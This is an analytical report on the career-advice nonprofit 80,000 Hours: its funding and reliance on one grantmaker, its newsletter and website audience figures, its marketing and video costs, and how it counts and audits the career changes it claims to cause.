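# 80,000 Hours: newsletter readership, funding and evidence of impact

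## What 80,000 Hours is and who pays for it

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. The name is a rough count of the hours in a working life (40 a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started the organization in Oxford in 2011. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it.

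In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours lists six programmes. The website publishes profiles of global problems and reviews of careers, and a newsletter goes out to more than half a million addresses. The podcast consists mostly of long interviews with experts, 45 of them in 2024. A video team, new in 2025, makes films about AI risk for YouTube. Advisers speak to people one to one, and in 2024 they received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. The job board published 5,498 vacancies that year. The headhunting service, for a time called sourcing, sends employers lists of possible candidates. 80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023, when it knew more candidates and saw more roles in AI safety. In a job advertisement of August 2026, it wrote that roughly half the people who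 eventually got the jobs it searched for had never been in its database.

### From reader to changed career

These programmes form a chain that begins when someone comes across a video, an advertisement or a search result and starts reading or listening. Some of these people subscribe to the newsletter. Some subscribers then apply for advising or click through to the job board, and a few of them change careers. 80,000 Hours hopes they will do more good in the new career than they would have done otherwise. It calls such a result a "plan change", meaning a major career decision that a person says they might not have made without 80,000 Hours.

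Nearly every figure 80,000 Hours publishes measures one link of this chain, and the early links are far easier to count. Software logs visits and sign-ups automatically. To count a plan change, somebody has to find the person, ask about it, and judge what would have happened anyway. More subscribers may not lead to more plan changes, since a campaign can bring in a hundred thousand subscribers of whom hardly any would consider changing jobs. Some people also skip the early links, because a headhunter can recommend a candidate who has never opened the newsletter.

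In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the announcement changed how staff spend their time rather than the ranking. Staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they wanted to influence the transition before laws and norms settled. Older articles on other problems stay online but get less promotion. Roles outside AI must meet a higher standard to be listed on the job board, and new content is judged by the question "How much does this work help make AI go better?"

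One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, found the new direction valuable but wanted it launched under a separate name. The commenter argued that it would be hard for anyone else to rebuild a career adviser that covered many causes and had built up trust and search rankings over thirteen years. 80,000 Hours replied that a second site remained possible, but that the real decision concerned its existing staff and website, and that the website did not convey how urgent the team believed AI to be.

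The shift also affects how to interpret the subscriber statistics, because a running total combines people who subscribed in 2022 with people who subscribed in 2026, when the service was narrower.

### Independence, costs and staff

80,000 Hours was a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, until 1 April 2025. It announced in December 2023 that it would leave, about a year after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The collapse had disrupted the leadership of 80,000 Hours. Its chief executive left to run the British arm of Effective Ventures and did not return, and Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. The separation produced two British entities. 80,000 Hours Limited runs the programmes, while the 80,000 Hours Foundation, the registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property.

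Each has its own board, with one member in common. Katie Hearsum, who chairs the Foundation's board, also appears in the organisation's review among the people whose plan changes it had recently added to its website. This is unsurprising in such a small field, but it is relevant because the board oversees an organisation whose main claim is that it changes careers.

Spending rose from $3.15M in 2020 to $10.38M in 2024, while the workforce grew from 14.7 to 36.8 full-time equivalents. Spending per full-time equivalent therefore rose from about $214,000 to $282,000. Marketing explains much of that increase. It cost $2.83M in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts*, and without it the 2024 figure would be about $205,000 per full-time equivalent. The organisation had budgeted $12.57M for 2024 and underspent by 17%, with more than half of the shortfall in staff costs. Its budget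 for 2025 was $10.43M.

By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had 50 "primary" staff, according to its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025. Fifteen of them worked in operations, the largest team, which had taken over the finance and personnel work that Effective Ventures used to do. The series that ends at 36.8 includes contractors, so it isn't directly comparable with the 50. Without contractors, the figure for 2024 is 31.0, so recent growth has been faster than comparing 50 with 36.8 suggests. In May 2026, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours advertised eight more positions, with salaries from $90,000 to $253,000.

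In late 2023 a reader on the Forum pointed out that 80,000 Hours' staff had grown by about 35% in a year, while only one of its key metrics, clicks on job vacancies, had changed much. Another reader quoted the organisation's review of 2021–22, in which it guessed that there were diminishing returns to impact per staff member. Staff replied that hiring can still be worthwhile when returns diminish, and that people typically change plans one to four years after they first use the service. Asked for evidence, they said that much of the data they rely on contains personal details or comes from other people's unpublished analyses. That is a fair reason not to share the data, but it means outsiders can't check whether the extra staff have produced extra results.

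### Where the money comes from

By January 2026 the organisation had received about £45M in donations since its start, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. The page groups everyone who has given more than £25,000 into brackets. Coefficient Giving is the only donor in the top bracket, "over £20 million". The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1M and £2M. Donors further down the list include the Laidir Foundation, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the organisation's own staff, who have given up part of their salaries. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and his trading firm Alameda Research gave a smaller sum in 2018 and 2019.

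Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and this report cites its older pages under that name. The donor table puts it in a bracket with no upper limit, so the table does not show how large its share is. Its share can be worked out from the grantmaker's own records, where Open Philanthropy lists thirteen awards from 2017 to early 2025. The awards appear below beside the income and spending that 80,000 Hours reports for each year, all in millions of dollars.

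| Year | Awards for general support | Awards for marketing | Total income | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.125 | – | 2.03 | 0.73 |
| 2018 | 0.510 | – | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| 2019 | 4.796 | – | 7.18 | 2.39 |
| 2020 | 3.457 | – | 5.21 | 3.15 |
| 2021 | – | – | 1.21 | 3.41 |
| 2022 | 1.250 | 3.000 | 4.72 | 6.66 |
| 2023 | 1.200 + 5.575 + 4.250 | 2.492 + 2.400 | 17.80 | 9.06 |
| 2024 | 6.600 | – | 12.74 | 10.38 |
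| 2025 | – | 2.700 | – | 10.43 (budget) |

The awards add up to $39,355,325, of which $10.6M was for marketing. At exchange rates between $1.20 and $1.35 to the pound, the total is £29M to £33M. "Over £20 million" is therefore accurate, but the total is about £10M above that threshold. The grantmaker's share of the £45M is roughly 65% to 73%. In dollars, which avoids the exchange rate, the awards from 2017 to 2024 make up 70% of the $52.5M that 80,000 Hours reports as income in those years.

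Grant money often arrives well before 80,000 Hours spends it, so comparing one year's award with that year's spending is misleading. The February 2019 award was for two years, according to *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019) from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. In 2021 the grantmaker awarded nothing, and 80,000 Hours spent nearly three times its income. In 2023 the grantmaker awarded $15.9M, while 80,000 Hours spent $9.1M. The timing evens out over the eight years to 2024, when the grantmaker's awards totalled $36.7M and the organisation's spending totalled $36.9M. Other donors' gifts roughly match what the organisation added to its reserves.

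Two numbers in the table differ from other published figures. For the 2020 award, Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives $2,893,125 instead of $3,457,284, perhaps because another funder paid the difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by less than 2%. 80,000 Hours reported its 2019 income as $5.18M until 2024, when it corrected the figure to $7.18M because the original had left out a donation transferred from its parent charity. It disclosed the correction itself and says that its net assets figures, which it uses for budgeting, were right throughout.

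Funding after February 2025 is less clear. Coefficient Giving's list of grants, as of November 2025, ends with the February marketing award, but the donor table includes 2026 among the years in which Coefficient Giving gave. The 2026 entry could reflect a new grant or a late instalment of an old one. Either way, little of that money can be in the £45M. Reported income from 2012 to 2024 comes to $54M, or about £42M to £43M, which leaves only £2M or £3M for all of 2025, and the marketing award alone would account for most of that. With a budget above $10M, 80,000 Hours probably drew largely on its reserves in 2025, which fits the remark in its review that it was not fundraising at the time.

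### How the dependence grew

Coefficient Giving at first took care not to become the main funder. Its write-up of the first grant, by Open Philanthropy (2017), set a rule for the next one. The award for 2018 would be the smallest of three amounts: $1.25M, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or the sum that would bring its bank balance to $3.75M. The second condition gave other donors real leverage, since each dollar they gave could bring in another from the grantmaker. Staff there expected the formula to yield between $750,000 and $1.25M. It yielded $510,000, because, as Open Philanthropy explained, the amount from other donors turned out to be the smallest of the three. (The income table leaves about $0.9M from other sources in 2017, so the two organisations presumably counted different gifts or different dates.)

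In the same write-up, the grantmaker said it found some of the documents that 80,000 Hours had shared or published "salesy". It thought they gave the organisation more credit than was reasonable and understated the rest of the EA movement's contribution. It still expected the work to be worth the money.

A year later the award was nine times as large. For 2020, Open Philanthropy let a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and the explanation includes no cap tied to other donors. By late 2023 Open Philanthropy had covered 80% of the general budget for the nine months to mid-2024, and 80,000 Hours was asking other donors for the remaining 20%, or $1.2M, which implies a general budget of about $6M. Open Philanthropy was also paying for marketing, which was budgeted separately. If its $2.4M marketing award of October 2023 was for the same nine months, it funded about 86%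 of the two budgets combined.

A reader of the Forum asked why a small donor should give to 80,000 Hours if one funder will keep it going because it serves that funder's aims. The reader argued that people who care about other causes need a career service of their own. Staff replied that 80,000 Hours had been interested in longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a priority, for several years before the first grant. They added that people who do not share its priorities could reasonably give elsewhere, and that they welcomed alternatives such as Probably Good, a career service covering more causes.

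The dates support them on the first point. AI reached the top of the organisation's list in 2016, and the first award came in 2017, so the grantmaker's money did not cause that priority. This doesn't answer the small donor, who had asked whether a gift of $1,000 adds $1,000 to the budget or just saves Coefficient Giving the same amount. Under the rule for 2018, the gift could have added $2,000. For 2023, outsiders can't tell, because neither party has said what would have happened if the last 20% had not come in.

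Depending on this grantmaker also carries the risk that it could stop giving, a risk the former parent shared. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) lists the loss of a major donor among the charity's key risks and names the same grantmaker as the source of most of its funding. To mitigate this risk, the trustees rely on their expectation that the grantmaker would give ample warning before it stopped.

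### What an outsider can check

80,000 Hours has published reviews of its own work since its early years, and its *Organisational reviews* links to all of them. They have become much shorter. The 2019 review had 109 pages, the 2020 review had 42, and the 2021–22 review had 14 plus appendices. For 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours considered publishing nothing because it was not raising money, but then published what it called a minimal version, without plans or "opinionated reflections". It warned that the brevity made the text "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. Since then it has published short updates every six months.

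That unusually frank warning is a reason to give less weight to the tone of the recent material, but not to its numbers. The short updates still disclose some failures. The one on late 2025, for example, reports that the job board missed its target for clicks. But they mostly no longer include the long discussion of how staff arrived at their estimates and where they thought they had gone wrong, which an outside judge needs most.

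Audited accounts exist only for the years when 80,000 Hours was part of Effective Ventures, and its finances are hard to trace in them because it is one fund among many. In the British accounts, its fund fell from £6.08M in July 2024 to £0.99M in June 2025. The accounts record £1.81M of grants under 80,000 Hours for the year, up from £47,440 the year before, so some of the fall may be money moved to another entity as the project left rather than spending on programmes. The fund's income for the year was slightly negative after a deduction for central services, even though Coefficient Giving had awarded $6.6M in October 2024. That award presumably went through the American sister charity, which publishes separate accounts.

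The auditor, Crowe, gave the British accounts a clean opinion in February 2026. The opinion covers the financial statements but explicitly excludes the rest of the annual report, where the charity describes what its projects achieved, so it does not verify subscriber counts or plan changes.

The new entities do not yet have a comparable record. The Charity Commission registered the Foundation on 7 March 2025, and in May 2026 the Commission's *Accounts and annual returns 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* showed no accounts because none were due. A new charity has ten months from the end of its first financial period to file accounts. In early 2026 the finance team at 80,000 Hours was preparing for the organisation's first audit since becoming independent.

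## How to read the newsletter and website figures

The table shows the unaudited audience figures that 80,000 Hours published for 2020 to 2024. The last row gives the hours divided by the visits.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 179,337 | 170,725 | 279,037 | 428,532 | 562,535 |
| Website visits (millions) | 3.45 | 2.84 | 4.59 | 6.00 | 6.61 |
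| Hours spent on the website | 108,737 | 86,822 | 119,649 | 153,164 | 157,239 |
| Minutes per visit | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

80,000 Hours calls these figures its best guesses. Some differ from the numbers in its earlier reviews because it changed how it tracks users. For example, changes to its cookie banner in 2023 affected the growth figures enough that staff adjusted for them.

80,000 Hours published its 2025 totals as charts, which show the newsletter list growing more slowly than before and website visits falling. A year-end count for 2026 will not be possible until January 2027.

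### Subscribers

A subscriber is an email address on the list, so someone who hasn't opened an issue since 2022 counts the same as someone who reads every one. The count is also a net figure. It fell by 8,612 in 2021, which means more addresses left the list that year than joined it. 80,000 Hours doesn't appear to publish how many people join and leave, or what share of subscribers open an email or click on a link. *State of the EA Newsletter*, which covers a separate newsletter about effective altruism, discusses that newsletter's open rate and sets a goal of keeping its cost at $6 per click, weighted for impact.

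The little public information about how often subscribers open the newsletter comes from 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, which describes an error made in 2019. In April 2019, staff removed the invitation to subscribe from the homepage. They expected to lose many sign-ups, but thought the invitation mainly attracted people who weren't very engaged and put other visitors off. New subscriptions fell by about 40%. Staff took about eight months to check their assumption about engagement, and found that people who had joined through the homepage opened emails at a similar rate to other subscribers. They restored the invitation in November. *Our mistakes* doesn't give the rate, so it could have been high or low for both groups. 80,000 Hours may also have missed some career changes because of the lost sign-ups, since subscribers are more likely to fill in the survey that detects them.

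An email may go to fewer people than are on the newsletter list. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that a July 2025 mailing promoting a video went to 500,000 people, about 60,000 fewer than were on the list at the end of 2024. The 500,000 may be a rounded figure, since 80,000 Hours itself advertises "over 500,000" subscribers, or the organisation may skip dormant addresses.

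### Visits, readers and hours

The number of visits to the website is higher than the number of people who visit, because some people return. 80,000 Hours confused the two in a fundraising appeal in late 2023, when it claimed more than 4.5 million readers for the year. In December it corrected "readers" to "visits" and added that the site had had about 2 million unique visitors, or about 2.25 visits each. Even the number of unique visitors tends to overstate the number of people, because tracking software usually counts a person's phone and laptop separately.

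At the same ratio, the 6.6 million visits in 2024 would have come from about 2.9 million visitors. The author's note to Todd's *80,000 Hours*, the edition of the career guide that Penguin Random House published in May 2026, gives a higher figure of "four million readers a year" but doesn't define a reader. That figure looks too high for the website alone, but it could include people who read only the newsletter or a book.

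The average visit in 2024 lasted 1.4 minutes, which isn't long enough to read a career review. Presumably many people leave within seconds and a much smaller number read for a long time. 80,000 Hours mostly needs to know how many people read for a long time, which can't be worked out from the average.

"Engagement hours", a broader measure, are the organisation's estimate of the total time people spend with its website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles. The 2024 total was 578,733 hours, of which the podcast accounted for 65% and the website for 27%. The total apparently excludes time spent reading the newsletter in an inbox, using the job board or in advising. It also leaves out "most engagement time coming from paid marketing", which may mean only time spent watching advertisements or may also include time on the site after clicking on one. If it includes time on the site, the total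 understates what the advertising achieved.

A commenter on 80,000 Hours' Forum summary of its latest review divided the organisation's whole budget by these hours and got $14.9 per hour in 2022 and $18.0 in 2024. The budget covers advising and the job board but the hours don't, so growth in those two services may explain some of the rise.

### How 80,000 Hours bought its audience

Until January 2022, 80,000 Hours had no marketing team, and nearly all its readers came through search engines, social media posts and word of mouth. Its marketing budget then rose from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65M in 2022, most of it from Coefficient Giving. Bella (2023) argued in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* that the existing services had been cost-effective at changing careers, so it made sense to help more people find them.

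The team bought advertisements on social media, paid YouTubers to recommend 80,000 Hours, and offered a free book to people who joined the newsletter. It gave away 122,797 books from 2022 to 2024. From the start of 2023 to mid-2025, it spent $4.8M on advertisements and YouTube sponsorships.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent about $3M on marketing and gained 134,003 net new subscribers, or roughly $22 each. (The $2.83M in the accounts gives $21, and the budget for 2022 gives $24.) This is a rough guide to scale, not the price of a subscriber. The subscriber figure is net of people who left, so each sign-up cost less than $22. But some people would have joined without any marketing, which raises the cost of each extra subscriber. The money also paid for 32,312 books and had aims besides the newsletter. In 2022, for instance, about 7% of the marketing budget went directly to promoting the podcast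 and advising.

The free book also makes it harder to know why people subscribed. In 2022 an error let 1,700 people claim a copy without joining the newsletter, and staff concluded that the orders came from people who really wanted the book. Some subscribers probably wanted only the book too.

### Did the new subscribers read more?

The newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Over the same period, annual website visits rose by 44% and hours spent on the website by 31%. The gap in growth was widest in 2024, when the list grew by 31% and website hours by less than 3%.

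A Forum reader had noticed something similar in early 2023, in a comment on the summary of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021–22. The reader estimated that marketing spending, excluding free books, had risen about tenfold. Website hours were only 10% higher than in 2020, or about 40% higher than in 2021.

Bella, who had been the only person working on marketing in 2022, replied that most of the spending came in the second half of that year, when hours were 50% higher than in the same half of 2020. She said 2020 was also a poor baseline because the pandemic had caused a spike in traffic. New readers often take time to become engaged, and people who change careers do so about two years after first hearing of 80,000 Hours. The marketing was aimed at new people, with almost no effort to get existing users to read more. Website hours also excluded time spent reading the free books, which she thought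 came to at least tens of thousands of hours. People who arrived through marketing were also, on average, less interested in the advice, which she called "probably a pretty big factor".

Arden Koehler, who ran the website, added that the organisation had stopped updating its popular career guide in 2019. The guide gradually lost readers, but traffic to a viral article about COVID-19 hid the decline for a year. The site also published little in 2021.

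Two more years of data make some of these explanations less convincing. A late start in 2022 can't explain why website hours barely changed in 2024, and by then the two years had passed for people who joined in 2022. The explanation that new recruits were less interested has held up better, and it fits the steady fall in minutes per visit.

Advertising may explain less of the growth in website hours than it seems to. 80,000 Hours brought back its career guide in a new edition in 2023, and this could account for much of that year's 28% rise in hours. Newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher in the month after the guide's launch than in the month before, and weekly time on the site was about 30% higher over the first six months.

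However, applications for advising rose by 67% from 2022 to 2024, and clicks on job vacancies more than doubled, so some new subscribers may have skipped the articles and gone straight to the services. That would matter more to 80,000 Hours than reading time. But the job board also improved in those years, and the public figures don't show how many of the applicants or clicks came from the newsletter.

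### The 2025 analysis

80,000 Hours analysed its marketing in the second quarter of 2025. The marketing had previously met or exceeded expectations on average, but the new analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting "particularly promising users" as cheaply as staff wanted. The organisation decided to cut marketing from about $3M a year to about $1M, keep the free books, and put more effort into content that people find without advertising, especially video. Coefficient Giving had awarded another $2.7M for marketing only a few months earlier.

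80,000 Hours has published its conclusion that the advertising was too expensive, but not the calculation behind it. Outsiders can't tell how staff identified a promising user, how much each one cost, or how far the advertisements fell short. The conclusion is still credible, since it counts against the team's own earlier work and led to a large cut. It also makes the subscriber total weaker evidence of impact, because the list grew fastest in the years when 80,000 Hours was buying those advertisements.

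In the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours scaled back the marketing meant to bring in newsletter subscribers. It names this as the primary cause of both the list's slower growth and the fall in website visits. If that's right, a good part of the earlier traffic depended on continued spending. The fall in visits is also a smaller loss than it looks if most of the missing visitors would have left within seconds.

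### The Penguin career guide

80,000 Hours tried to reach people in a different way with the new edition of its career guide. It says surveys suggest that more than 95% of college graduates have never heard of it. Its self-published 2017 guide reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped the new edition would reach about 200,000 within two years. That would still be far fewer people than are on the newsletter list, but readers who pay for a book and finish it may well be more interested than people who click on an advertisement.

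Penguin's *80,000 Hours* page calls the guide an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller, so it sold well in at least one week in Britain. 80,000 Hours' *We've Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch* collects praise from writers and former users but gives no figures for sales, sign-ups or website traffic. The jump in sign-ups after the 2023 edition is therefore the best available evidence of how the book might affect the newsletter. This evidence is weak because that edition was free online and the new one is mostly for sale in shops.

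### Podcast and video

Most of the recent growth in engagement hours came from outside the website, with the podcast accounting for three-quarters of the increase from 2022 to 2024. By June 2025, podcast engagement had reached an annual rate of 560,000 hours, up from 374,880 in 2024. YouTube accounted for 64% of the podcast's hours that month, and 80,000 Hours cautions that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its audience elsewhere.

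Video then overtook everything else. In July 2025 the new YouTube channel, AI in Context, released a film about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The team had expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. A second film, in October, covered the "MechaHitler" incident involving the chatbot Grok. By late December the films had 8.9 million and 2.7 million views, according to Messinger, who runs the video programme. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that they had passed 10 million and 3 million.

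People had watched the two films for about 1.8 million hours by December, three times the organisation's engagement hours for the whole of 2024. Messinger put the cost at $0.11 an hour for the first film and $0.39 for the second, including staff time. (The second film's reported cost of $174,000 and 419,000 hours give $0.42.)

Messinger values an hour of video at less than an hour spent reading the website, because viewers are less likely to belong to the target audience and watch more passively. The estimates range from a third of an hour of reading to a three-hundredth. The two films are therefore worth between two weeks and almost four years of website reading at the 2024 rate. At the low estimate, the equivalent of an hour of reading cost about $33 for the first film and $117 for the second. Messinger considers the films competitive even at that estimate with other programmes that 80,000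 Hours thinks worthwhile, but the retrospective doesn't give those programmes' costs.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) tried to compare such channels from the outside. They multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the quality of the audience, how well a video conveys its message, and how far the evaluator agrees with that message, then divided by cost. Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote an existing video bought about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. They put the cost of the AI 2027 film at $126,000, compared with Messinger's figure of $160,000. The direct costs are almost the same, so the difference comes from how each values staff time.

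The scores are subjective, and commenters disputed much of the data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short videos about AI safety, recalculated his own TikTok channel's score as 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. Other commenters objected to valuing the hundredth minute of a video as much as the first. One of them, Michael Dickens, ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead. AI in Context came second with 36, far behind Trazzi's 217 and barely ahead of two others with 35. AI in Context does well on either measure, but its result then rested on one hit video, which Messinger agreed was a poor basis for prediction. Its second film did less well but still drew millions of viewers, so the first film's success was not a fluke.

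All these comparisons measure only viewing. When a commenter asked what the video team was evaluating for, Messinger replied that the team had not yet chosen an end metric, "so we don't know how much impact we're having".

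## How career changes are counted, and what an outside check found

Since its early years, 80,000 Hours has tried to count the careers it changes, not just hours and clicks. It has changed how it counts them several times, so totals from different years often can't be compared.

### How a survey answer became a score

The first counts came mostly from surveys. 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) describes one that staff advertised in the newsletter and elsewhere, with a $200 prize for one random respondent. Of the 218 people who replied, 85 said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans significantly. Staff then removed 13 people they had already counted and checked the rest against their criteria.

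By 2018, 80,000 Hours' main measure was a points total called "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" (IASPC). Staff learned of plan changes through surveys or by asking people they had advised. According to the appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours counted a change only if the person said they had shifted their plans because of 80,000 Hours and they expected to have more impact as a result.

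Staff then estimated how likely the person was to have made the change anyway, and how much more good they would do than in their alternative career. One published example is a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who already wanted to work on reducing existential risk. After 80,000 Hours advised him, he went to Georgetown University for a master's degree in security studies. He thought there was a less than 50% chance he would have been on this path without 80,000 Hours, and that he would otherwise probably be taking a less prestigious degree at home. The gain in his case is the difference in good done between two fairly similar careers, multiplied by the chance that 80,000 Hours caused the change.

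Finally, staff put the case in a bucket worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. One point was roughly the value of a typical new member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Ten points often meant a one-in-ten chance of reaching a 100-point position, and a graduate student aiming at AI safety might qualify. To earn 100 points, someone had to move into a promising position in one of the organisation's priority careers, such as AI strategy research at OpenAI. Staff interviewed the people in the most valuable cases and asked donors and organisations in the field to guess what the change was worth. They lowered the score if the person later didn't follow through.

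This method can count the same benefit twice. The appendix gives the example of Sally, whose career change is worth 50 units. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour, and she would not have changed without both. Each group can then claim all 50 units. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither gets any credit. 80,000 Hours knew of the problem but had not found a better rule. The overlap is large in practice. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans.

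### Twenty-one people and half the points

The table shows the plan changes that 80,000 Hours had recorded by the end of 2018, with the points they carry.

| Rating | Plan changes | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 | 31% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 16% |

Subtracting about 100 points for five negative ratings and nine downgrades leaves roughly 6,200. The 21 people in the bottom two rows are 1% of the cases but account for nearly half of the points. Moving the top person down one bucket would remove 900 points, as much as deleting 900 of the smallest changes. 80,000 Hours thought the weights should be even more spread out, which would concentrate the total further.

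The same person accounted for most of the growth in 2017. 80,000 Hours introduced its two highest ratings that year and reported that its new points had doubled from about 1,200 to 2,400. Without that person's 1,000 points, they would have grown by about 17%. There was no second case of that size in 2018, and the yearly total fell.

80,000 Hours calculated that every 100 points had cost it $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time. It reported totals of $3.2M, 27 staff years and about 6,000 points. Those totals give the same staff time, but about $53,000 per 100 points. A cost of $45,000 would require total spending of $2.7M, and the review doesn't explain the difference.

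To judge whether this was a good return, 80,000 Hours estimated that a median 100-point change added at least one year of work about as valuable as a year of work by its own staff. Each 100 points took 0.45 years of staff time, so the estimated benefit was more than double the time spent. If the true impact was half as large, 100 points took $107,000 and 0.9 staff years, and the median change roughly broke even.

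Donors and researchers had valued such a change at $1M to $3M. Even half that looks far above the cost, before counting what the staff could have achieved in other jobs. If a year of their work is worth about as much as a 100-point change, 0.9 years of it offsets most of the gain. The calculation also leaves out later benefits from work already done, which would improve the result. 80,000 Hours expected about 1,000 more points a year even if it cut back its activities drastically.

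### Ajeya Cotra's check

Halving the impact is a realistic test because the only outside check with a public result produced that figure. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, the main funder, contacted some of the people behind the top cases in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours' mistakes page, some described a much smaller role for it than the one given in the review. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the impact of the tracked plan changes by a factor of two.

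80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too ready to believe people who said it had changed the direction of their careers, and called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. The problem was worst for people who already had ties to the effective altruism movement, because the movement often helps its members change careers anyway.

80,000 Hours reviewed its old cases and found that five rated 100 or more did not meet its new standard. Removing them would take only about 8% off the total if each was rated 100, or 23% if one was the 1,000-point case and the others were rated 100. Most of the halving must therefore come from giving 80,000 Hours less credit for the remaining cases.

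The review of old cases found other errors. When 80,000 Hours credited itself with getting someone into a job two years early, it had not properly subtracted the skills and contacts the person would have gained in those two years. It had also estimated the value of its staff's time in a confused way, which probably made its cost-effectiveness look better. At least one error had the opposite effect. Staff had become stricter about 10-point ratings, so the number for 2018 was probably about 20% too low.

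Cotra's estimate deserves a lot of weight because she checked with the people themselves, and because 80,000 Hours published a result that reflected poorly on it. The estimate is still rough, and the public account doesn't say how many people she contacted or how she chose them. Her employer had also funded the work she was checking, though a funder has good reason to want an accurate answer. Coefficient Giving kept funding 80,000 Hours, so it evidently still thought the work was worthwhile.

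### The two measures that followed

80,000 Hours replaced IASPC with two measures, which took about one person-year of work to create in 2019. The first, for the most important cases, is "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years" (DIPY). The unit is a year of work at the peak of someone's career, weighted by how much good the work does and discounted if it lies in the future. Staff write a case study that covers what else influenced the person and what would have happened otherwise. They often interview the person and others who can judge the work, then make a rough calculation.

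An invented example shows how much depends on judgement. Suppose advice brings a researcher into a field three years early. One rater thinks there's a 40% chance that this would not have happened otherwise, and values the work at half the benchmark. Before discounting, that gives 3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6 years. A second rater halves both guesses, which is not obviously unreasonable either, and gets 0.15 years, a quarter of the first result.

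Brenton Mayer, who ran the impact evaluation until late 2022, later listed the measure's defects on the Forum. It lags by years and takes hundreds of hours to produce. Raters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Most of the evidence comes from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, and interviewees may be too polite to say that the organisation made little difference. (Todd wrote that a third party had done one year's interviews to reduce this bias.) The case studies can't be published. The measure captures only a small fraction of the organisation's impact, and it misses side effects on other people. Mayer still thought it was the closest he had come to a good single metric, but he preferred to weigh it alongside surveys and other evidence.

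The second measure, the "criteria-based plan change" (CBPC), is a simpler count that covers more people. In the 2022 user survey, a case qualified if someone had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. This threshold is low, since a change could qualify even if it was 70% likely to happen anyway. Of 1,021 respondents who said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 qualified. If all of them were exactly at the threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. Staff judged 19 cases most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive, leaving two-thirds in neither group. They have also estimated the value of a random sample of CBPCs to compare it with that of the top cases.

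80,000 Hours (2021) reported the first results under both measures: 188 CBPCs (coincidentally the same number as in the 2015 title) and 11 net new top plan changes, after adding 12 and removing one on a second look. The organisation estimated that plan changes per staff member in 2018–2019 were 20% lower than it had thought a year earlier. It also believed it had caused fewer changes in each of those years than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Its leading explanation was that rapid audience growth from 2015 to 2017 had reached a new group of people, some of whom were easy to help, and that this could happen only once. If that's right, adding subscribers can lead to more plan changes for a while, but each new group of subscribers may produce fewer.

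### The 604 and the 2,000

In its late 2023 fundraising appeal, 80,000 Hours said it had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022 and estimated the true number at closer to 2,000. The tracked total is far below the 2,140 positive cases in the 2018 table, presumably because the newer definition excludes most of the old one-point changes, such as donation pledges.

Getting from 604 to 2,000 requires assuming that 80,000 Hours learns of about 30% of the career changes it causes. It surely misses many, since most people have no reason to report a new job to a website they once read. But the appeal doesn't show where the 30% comes from, and the total would be about 1,200 if staff learn of half the changes, or about 4,000 if they learn of 15%.

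80,000 Hours could test the assumption by comparing two independent ways of finding people. The estimate would look reasonable if its advisers already knew about 30% of the plan changes that a survey found, but if they knew about most of them, few would be left to find. The test would still have trouble accounting for people whom no method reaches. They may differ from the rest, since someone whose life changed because of an article is more likely to spend 20 minutes on a questionnaire.

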